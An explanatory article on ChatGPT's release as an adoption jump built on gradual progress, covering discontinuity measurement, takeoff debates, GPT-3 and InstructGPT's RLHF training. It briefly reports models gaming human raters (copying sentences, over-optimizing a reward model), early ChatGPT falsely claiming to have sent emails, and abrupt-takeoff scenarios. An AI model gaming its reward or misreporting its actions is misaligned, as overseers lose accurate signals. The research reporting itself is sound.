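# ChatGPT's release: a sudden public breakthrough built on gradual technical progress

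## What a discontinuity is and why it matters for AI takeoff

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures in 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from a Chinese technology outlet. Little of the technology was new on launch day. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a refined version of a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The company expected a minor release. Many employees did not notice the launch, and when some colleagues bet on the number of first-week users, the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. The service passed a million users within five days.

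Several people close to the technology thought that AI itself had not jumped that November. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that he had seen the models improve gradually. Nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT, he said, because the company had already trained a much stronger model, GPT-4. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, complained in January 2023 that the press and the public saw ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough far ahead of everyone else's work. Fortune (2023) reported that AI researchers generally agreed with his main point. Models can improve gradually while the number of people using them rises suddenly, so the two have to be considered separately.

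### Language models and how people reach them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of writing and computer code, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Training maximises the sum of log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the whole body of text. To produce writing, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

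A base model has had only this training. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview with Patel, Schulman said that base models "basically do autocomplete". To get useful work from one, people had to write a careful prompt, usually with worked examples for the model to continue.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. It then used people's rankings of the model's answers to train it to give the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A few examples can be enough to change a model's behavior. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or ordered a car. Schulman told Patel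 that roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do something like this fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's measured performance. By the time of that interview, GPT-4's Elo score, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, was about 100 points higher than the original version's. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to training after the base-model stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. So ChatGPT could have been more capable than its predecessors even though it was a fine-tuned version of an older model.

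OpenAI's API (application programming interface) is a paid service that lets developers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT. In the same article, Schulman said that the models' scores on standard tests did not differ substantially. Unlike the API, which was for people who write software, ChatGPT only required users to type into a web page.

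### Four kinds of discontinuity

The research group AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect. The definition comes from the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a study of past technologies. It does not specify which trend to use, and a new technology has several that could show a discontinuity.

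A capability discontinuity is a jump in what the best systems can do, well beyond the earlier trend. The usual evidence is scores on a fixed set of tests. An adoption discontinuity is a jump in how many people use a technology, whether or not the technology itself has suddenly improved. An attention discontinuity is a jump in how much the press, the public and governments notice a technology, which might show up in counts of news articles or parliamentary debates. An investment discontinuity is a jump in the money and computing power that companies and governments commit to a technology.

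The figures below are invented. They describe a technology whose makers launched a free website in year 5, giving the public access to a system that only developers could use before.

| Year | Best test score | Users (millions) | News articles per month | Investment ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 54 | 2 | 110 | 220 |
| 3 | 58 | 3 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 62 | 4 | 130 | 260 |
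| 5 | 66 | 55 | 140 | 280 |
| 6 | 70 | 56 | 150 | 300 |

The number of users leaps from 4 million to 55 million, and every other column keeps its old pace. Someone who tracked only users would conclude that a revolution had taken place in year 5, even though nothing unusual happened to the test scores. In real cases, one measure rarely jumps alone, because a surge of new users tends to attract reporters and investors. Capability could also jump while the number of users stayed at 4 million, if a company built a system that scored 90 in year 4 and kept it in-house.

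### Measuring a jump in years

Some yardstick is necessary if "jump" is to mean more than "surprise". The one in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is the number of years of earlier progress that a single development covers at once. Take the new value, subtract the last one, and divide by the earlier rate of progress per year. Then subtract the years that really passed between the two measurements:

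discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly progress − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

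In the invented table, the number of users grows by 51 million in one year, compared with an earlier rate of one million a year. By this method, that is 51 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of 50 years. The other three columns show no discontinuity.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If the first four user figures had been 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 million, doubling every year, the same leap from 4 to 55 million would be about 3.8 doublings. The discontinuity would shrink to 2.8 years, too small for AI Impacts to count. The shape of the trend matters just as much for the *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship. AI Impacts, using Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for the missing general record, found that it was roughly 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were expected to grow exponentially. The lead falls to 11 or 13 years if they were expected to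 follow a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on what is measured. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists how much a gin can process per minute under laboratory conditions, how much users process per day, and how many gins exist. Laboratory speed measures capability and the number of gins measures adoption, so one can jump without the other. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though it considers the evidence for this weak.

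Two of the method's rules matter for a case like ChatGPT. The method needs at least two earlier measurements to establish a trend, so a new kind of product may have no score in its first years. It also compares each new value with the old trend. If progress stalls for a century and then returns to that trend overnight, the method records no discontinuity, though people who lived through it would probably still call it sudden.

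The ten-year threshold is also coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the error rate of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that many researchers credit with starting the boom in present-day AI methods, though the group had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison. A system that arrived three years ahead of trend would fall below the threshold, even though three years could be most of the time that a government had planned to spend preparing for it.

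### The takeoff question

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some people, the best known being the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, expect AI to reach and pass through this period by visible intermediate stages. They reason that whoever can build an astonishing system in one year could probably have built a slightly less astonishing one the year before, and that the lesser system would already have been useful enough to change the economy. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, such a gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to get governments on board, but it would be messy, with many competing companies and states and nobody in overall control.

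Others, among them the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect a late, abrupt jump. AI could remain a collection of useful tools and specialists for decades, until somebody finds a missing ingredient or AI systems become good enough at designing their own successors. AI might then advance far beyond human ability in anything from a few hours to a few years. With so little warning, researchers would need to have safety methods ready beforehand, without having tested them on anything nearly as capable. Whoever built the first such system might decide what happened next.

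Governments have a practical reason to care how much warning to expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Intermediate stages would ease the dilemma by supplying evidence sooner, but only if somebody notices them. Most governments may never hear about a model that is a real step in capability if it is offered through an API and has few users.

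No one has yet observed a complete AI takeoff, so both camps look to the history of other technologies. If most inventions followed a series of slightly worse versions, that is some reason to expect the same of advanced AI. An abrupt takeoff looks less strange if world-changing inventions often appeared with no half-working predecessor. Astral Codex Ten lists the Industrial Revolution, computers, ships and chess programs as examples of gradual progress. The abrupt examples are nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that far outplayed earlier software at the board game Go. Alexander complains that there are enough analogies to support any conclusion.

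AI Impacts began its investigation partly to replace arguments from favourite examples with a rough estimate of how often large jumps happen in technology. Evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower that estimate. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a century or more. Only ten events produced a jump that was both larger than a century and a clear break with the earlier trend. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contained no jump of even ten years. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their totals as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies.

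Thirty of the 38 trends in their collection track physical quantities or the features and performance of products, such as the brightness of lamps, the height of buildings and the amount of cotton one worker can gin in a day. At most eight concern a whole industry or society at large, such as the number of books that Western Europe produced. The collection is therefore a fair guide to sudden gains in capability but a poor one to sudden gains in users, attention or money.

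## GPT-3, 2020: a large technical step with a small audience

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 and opened to selected developers that June. AI researchers saw it as a major advance and the press covered it heavily, but it took about two years to attract as many sign-ups as ChatGPT later gained in five days.

### What was new about GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion, and the largest earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token had 17 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) changed the design very little. They mostly made the model larger and trained it for longer on more text.

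GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the previous record holder, but language models were already growing fast. The record rose from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, a 170-fold increase in roughly 20 months. At that pace, another tenfold increase would take about nine months. GPT-3 came about three months after the 17-billion-parameter model, so it was roughly half a year ahead of the trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

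Text prediction also improved smoothly. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Earlier research had found that loss falls along a regular curve as developers use more computing power for training. The new models used up to 100 times more computing power than that research had covered, and their loss stayed close to the curve.

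Some individual abilities improved much more abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and less than 10% of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones. Someone who followed only the loss curve would have had little reason to expect that jump.

The paper's title refers to few-shot prompting, or putting a few worked examples of a task into the text the model will continue. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples of each new task. Few-shot prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the examples affect only the current output. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. GPT-2 mostly lacked this few-shot ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

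On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with them. The best fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up scored 60.5%. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the previous record was 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% when the prompt set the passages out as fill-in-the-blank exercises, so more than half of the gain over the record came from the prompt. GPT-3 did worse than a fine-tuned model on Natural Questions, another question-answering test, scoring 29.9% with examples against 36.6%.

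Brown and colleagues also had about 80 Americans try to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, while random guessing would have given 50%.

### Prompting a model that only continues text

A good prompt for GPT-3 looked like the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. One task in the paper was to remove stray characters from words. A few-shot prompt for it might look like this (the words are invented for illustration):

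```
g.a!r/d e.n = garden
w!i n.t/e r = winter
b/r.i d!g.e = bridge
m.a!r/k e.t =
```

If the model has picked up the pattern, "market" is by far the most likely continuation. GPT-3 got 8% of such words right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. TechHQ's *OpenAI launches the 'API'* quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that after a few questions and answers the model is suddenly "in Q&A mode".

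GPT-3 often failed to do what it was asked. Jan Leike told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well produce more requests of the same kind. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example in which GPT-3 continued with four new requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

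A single word in the prompt could determine whether GPT-3 gave a usable answer. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), Ye, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University gave the GPT-3 base model 100 items from each of several datasets, without worked examples. They ran the test with and without the word "Answer" at the end of the prompt, and counted the responses that contained a usable answer, right or wrong.

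| Task | Usable with "Answer" | Usable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 100% | 0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 86% | 0% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 100% | 33% |
| What does a reviewer think of a laptop's feature? | 87% | 13% |
| What does a reviewer think of an aspect of a restaurant? | 13% | 14% |
| Is a film review positive? | 94% | 95% |

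The word made no real difference for film reviews, where the model nearly always answered anyway, or for restaurant reviews, where it rarely did. But putting three worked examples in the prompt raised the model's accuracy on restaurant reviews from 10% to 99%. This is an example of latent capability, which is something an existing model can already do but most people have not yet seen or used. Examples helped much less when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Three of them raised accuracy only from 31% to 35%, about what guessing among the three possible labels would give.

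### Who could use GPT-3, and for what

OpenAI opened the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial by invitation. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it would review every application built on the API before launch. It considered misuse especially easy with open-ended products, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A general chatbot for the public fits that description closely, so the early rules discouraged the kind of product that ChatGPT became.

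OpenAI (2020) reported in September that it had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API in its first three months. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, and the models were producing 4.5 billion words a day. One app, Viable, summarized customer feedback, and another, by Fable Studio, generated dialogue for a virtual-reality character.

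OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) still put the number of developers in the tens of thousands. In June 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022). That figure leaves out people who used GPT-3 only through other companies' products, many of whom may not have known which model they were using.

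Many early products helped people write. Dale's *GPT-3* (2020), a column on the language-technology industry, listed tools that drafted emails, job descriptions and advertising copy. Dale thought these uses were fairly safe because a person could edit or reject the text. Jasper, a start-up selling an AI writing tool, also used the API instead of building its own model, according to Sacra's *OpenAI API Enabled Rapid AI Apps*. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggests code as programmers type. It used Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 with extra training on code. These products hid the prompting from their users, but each did a narrow job.

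### How the press, researchers and investors responded

GPT-3 brought a sharp rise in press attention in 2020, but no comparable rise in use. Dale judged it the most significant AI news event of the year by amount of coverage. In August, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that hundreds of media outlets had covered it. The New York Times ran a headline about machines getting "terrifyingly good" at writing. Other headlines were more mixed, such as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Altman himself called the hype "way too much".

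*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarized a meeting where participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected still larger models to improve further. Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had a poor grasp of reality. For example, when the programmer Kevin Lacker asked it who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2020).

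Some investors were enthusiastic. Delian Asparouhov called GPT-3 "a race car for the mind", according to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*. OtherSideAI, which made one of the email tools, raised $2.6 million in late 2020. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, licensed the model for its own products.

### Why so few people used it

The waiting list is the obvious explanation for GPT-3's small audience in the API's first 17 months. OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers when the list ended and a million sign-ups about seven months later. If those figures are comparable, more than 90% of the sign-ups came after the list ended, but they may not be, since many people who open an account never build anything. The API was open without a waiting list for a year before ChatGPT's release, and it still grew far more slowly than ChatGPT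 did.

Another OpenAI product suggests that a tool can attract a large audience despite a waiting list and a price. DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, had 200 outside users in March 2022. It still had a waiting list that summer, when OpenAI began charging for it. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports more than 1.5 million users by September. People could type a phrase and see at once whether they liked the picture.

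Price was a small obstacle for a curious individual. The largest GPT-3 model cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens until September 2022, when OpenAI cut the price to $0.02. Around the time of the cut, Analytics India Magazine reported that new users got $18 of free credit. At the old price, that was enough for 300,000 tokens, or more than 200,000 words. Price mattered much more to anyone who wanted to offer the model to the public for free. At the old price, a developer with a million users who each used 1,000 tokens a day would have owed OpenAI $60,000 a day. Price may explain why no outside company launched a free general chatbot on GPT-3, but it does not explain why so few people tried the model themselves.

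The weak quality of GPT-3's output was a problem. Dale noted that many of the impressive samples circulating were the best of several attempts. The Guardian, for instance, had assembled its much-discussed GPT-3 essay from the best parts of eight outputs. GPT-3 also produced falsehoods as fluently as facts, so users could not tell when an answer was wrong unless they already knew the right one. It was therefore a poor source of information, but still useful for drafting text that a person would check.

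But poor answers often resulted from poor prompts. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could handle nearly all the restaurant reviews it had handled badly without them, but a newcomer had no way of knowing that. OpenAI's Playground web page let account holders try prompts without writing code, but they still had to know how to write a prompt for a base model. Difficulty of use is therefore the best explanation for the small audience after November 2021, and unreliable answers added to the problem. OpenAI addressed part of the difficulty in January 2022, when it made models trained to follow instructions the default on its API.

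## InstructGPT, January 2022: training GPT-3 to follow instructions

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a group of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions, the default in its API. RLHF, the main method used to train them, was more than four years old by then and was first applied to video games and simulated robots.

### From backflips to summaries

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. This suits games that keep a score. A good backflip or a helpful answer is much harder to score with a formula, though people can usually recognize one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second program to predict people's judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

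Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on about 700 such choices worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make. Others had trained programs on human preferences before, but on much simpler tasks.

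Schulman told Manke that OpenAI's safety team pursued this work to get models to do what people want. The team next applied the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach it to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

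The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Contractors liked the results, possibly because a copied sentence is easy to check for accuracy. The model had learned to produce text that contractors rated highly, which was not quite the same as learning to summarize.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and supervised the contractors more closely. The models summarized Reddit posts, and contractors compared the results with summaries written by the people who had posted them. The contractors preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Some of this advantage came from the RLHF models writing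 longer summaries. Still, 16 months before InstructGPT became the default, OpenAI had evidence that human feedback could matter more than a tenfold increase in size.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers typed into the API. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test.

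The researchers needed instructions to train on, but GPT-3's users rarely wrote any, so contractors wrote many of the first ones. In January 2021 OpenAI released an early version of InstructGPT on its API. Prompts that people typed into the API's Playground page then supplied most of the material for the later stages of training.

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from API users | Total |
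|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote a good answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these human demonstrations. The answers, including a set kept aside for checking, total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels.

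**The reward model.** For each prompt in the next dataset, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a six-billion-parameter language model altered to put out a single score instead of the next token. Training minimizes this loss:

```
loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]
```

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor ranked higher and y_l is the one ranked lower. The reward model's score for an answer is r_θ, where θ is the model's parameters. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. E is an average over the dataset of comparisons. K is the number of answers the contractor ranked, and C(K,2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, from 6 for four answers to 36 for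 nine. Dividing by C(K,2) stops prompts with many answers from dominating the loss.

The moon-landing request that GPT-3 handled badly can serve as an example, with invented scores. The contractor prefers answer A, which tells the story in simple words, to answer B, which is a list of further requests. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The model has in effect predicted a 73% chance that the contractor would prefer A, so the loss for this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor had chosen B, the loss would have been about 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the contractor's choice relative to the other answer's. If the difference grows to 2.5, the predicted chance rises to 92% and the loss falls to 0.08.

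Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding five to both would change nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this way of scoring to Elo ratings in chess. A one-point difference in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last stage, the model from the demonstration stage writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody rates these answers by hand. The training maximizes this objective:

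```
objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]
               + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | the parameters of the language model in training |
| x, y | a prompt and the model's answer to it; in the last term, x is a piece of GPT-3's original training text |
| r_θ(x, y) | the reward model's score for the answer |
| π_RL(y\|x) | the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x |
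| π_SFT(y\|x) | the same probability under the model from the demonstration stage |
| β | the strength of the penalty for drifting from that starting model, set at 0.02 |
| E | an average over prompts and the model's answers |
| E_pretrain | an average over GPT-3's original training text |
| γ | the weight on continuing to predict that text well, set at 27.8 |

Suppose that answer A, with its score of 1.2, has become 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 and A's net score is 1.14. Suppose also that the reward model overrates an odd 100-token answer at 1.5. If each of its tokens has become 1.35 times as likely, the whole answer has become about ten trillion times as likely, because the probabilities multiply. The logarithm of that number is about 30, so the penalty is 0.6 and the odd answer's net score is 0.9,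 lower than A's.

Without such a penalty, the language model can drift towards text that earns a high score but that people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarizers with penalties of different strengths. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with much more, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted the opposite.

### What the training achieved

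For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers whose text they had kept out of the training data. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, which two of the researchers had spent an hour each competing to find. Contractors even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

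InstructGPT also made up information less often. In tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of its outputs included something invented, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The researchers still found a preference for InstructGPT when they checked for two possible biases in the comparison. The judges had also produced the training data, so they might have rewarded their own tastes, but new contractors who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT about as often. The test prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The ratings were still a matter of opinion, since the training contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

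InstructGPT made many mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. It also followed harmful instructions, and when prompted to write toxic text, it produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

### The alignment tax and the computing bill

Before the researchers added the text-prediction term, RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and French-to-English translation. They use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave as people want. If the tax is high, developers have a reason to keep using the more capable model, even though it is worse at following instructions.

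Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training reduced the performance losses on every test. This worked better than a stronger drift penalty, which did not solve the problem. InstructGPT even moved ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, but it remained behind on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took far less computing than training GPT-3 had. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of GPT-3's total. These figures leave out the reward model and the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.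 They concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, more of this training was a better investment than a larger model.

### Better access to what GPT-3 could already do

So little training could not have taught the model much about the world. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short piece of code and asked what a list in it was for. GPT-3 continued the prompt with four multiple-choice options, though it does answer the question about half the time. InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right. In another example, the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Code and French were both rare in the fine-tuning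 data, so InstructGPT's ability to handle them must have come mostly from GPT-3's original training.

The contractors' preference for the small model over the full-size GPT-3 is further evidence. The small model has less than a hundredth of the parameters and almost certainly stores far fewer facts, so the contractors must have been responding mainly to how well it did what they asked.

The few-shot comparison gives a rough idea of how much a skilled user could have got out of GPT-3 without new training. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt corresponds to about 155. By that measure, a good prompt closed nearly half of the gap. The best prompt that two experts could find in an hour each did not close the rest. Better access to the model's abilities was therefore a real improvement even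 for experts, because some jobs need a model that answers reliably rather than half the time.

It is hard to say whether this was a capability discontinuity, because there was no earlier trend in such ratings to compare it with. Model size is a crude substitute. InstructGPT's training improved the contractors' ratings at least as much as increasing the model from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters did. At the pace the largest language models grew between 2018 and early 2020, that increase would take about 19 months. This is a big gain for so little computing power, but far less than ten years of progress.

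### A quiet change of default

Before InstructGPT became the default, its models had been in beta on OpenAI's API for more than a year and were already handling about half of the API's traffic, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*.

The announcement got some attention from the technology press. Axios covered it in a short news item, *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), and Kahn devoted a special edition of a Fortune newsletter to it. Both presented InstructGPT mainly as progress in making AI do what people want, not as a product readers might try. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that RLHF would probably become a standard method for many tasks.

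Even specialists missed a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, which said that the models on the API used a "slightly different training method" from the one in the paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, later drew attention to the difference. The API models had learned by imitating human demonstrations and model outputs that contractors had rated seven out of seven, without the reinforcement-learning stage. RLHF may still have influenced them indirectly, because the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. The post's author had spent months discussing the supposed effects of RLHF on one of these models with dozens of people, none of whom had pointed out the mistake.

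## The GPT-3.5 models, 2022: how much better ChatGPT's underlying model was

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI put a new base model on its API without announcing a new generation of GPT. The new model did much better than GPT-3 on tests of knowledge and programming. The fine-tuning that produced ChatGPT added little to its scores on these tests, but made it better at conversation.

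### The GPT-3.5 family

OpenAI called the largest version of GPT-3 "davinci" and named most of its successors after it.

| Date | Model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | davinci (GPT-3) | Predicting the next token |
| January 2022 | text-davinci-001 (InstructGPT) | davinci, plus imitation of human demonstrations and top-rated model answers |
| March 2022 | code-davinci-002 (the GPT-3.5 base model) | Predicting the next token in ordinary text and computer code |
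| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, plus the same kind of imitation as text-davinci-001 |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | An improved text-davinci-002, trained with RLHF |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model, plus RLHF on conversations |
| March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | A chat model for the API, at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price |

The training data for code-davinci-002 included billions of lines of public source code, according to Ye and colleagues. OpenAI's documentation did not explain how else the model differed from GPT-3. The company offered it as a tool for completing code, so people who wanted help with an essay had little reason to try it. The name GPT-3.5 was also new to the public when ChatGPT came out, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg*, published a week later.

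It is not certain which of these models became ChatGPT. AIwire named text-davinci-003, but OpenAI specified only the GPT-3.5 series.

Comparing related models shows roughly where the improvements came from. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by the same method, so the difference between them mostly reflects the new base model. The difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 mostly reflects RLHF, because both descend from code-davinci-002. OpenAI may have changed the fine-tuning data each time, which would make both comparisons less reliable.

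### How training on conversations differed

InstructGPT learned mainly from single requests and answers, while ChatGPT learned from whole conversations. The people who wrote these conversations for OpenAI could see a model's suggestions while composing the assistant's replies. OpenAI then converted InstructGPT's training data into dialogue and mixed it with the new conversations.

The rankings for the reward model also came from conversations. OpenAI took chats between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and had the model write several alternatives. The trainers ranked these, so the reward model learned which reply people preferred given the conversation so far. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

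In one example from OpenAI's launch post, a user asked for a description of Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's response treated the visit as real and described Columbus as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's response stated that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

In another example, a programmer pasted in some faulty code. ChatGPT asked for more context, and the programmer replied that an error message never appeared. ChatGPT kept up the conversation but got the diagnosis wrong. It suggested that the program never closed a certain channel, although the pasted code already contained an instruction to close it.

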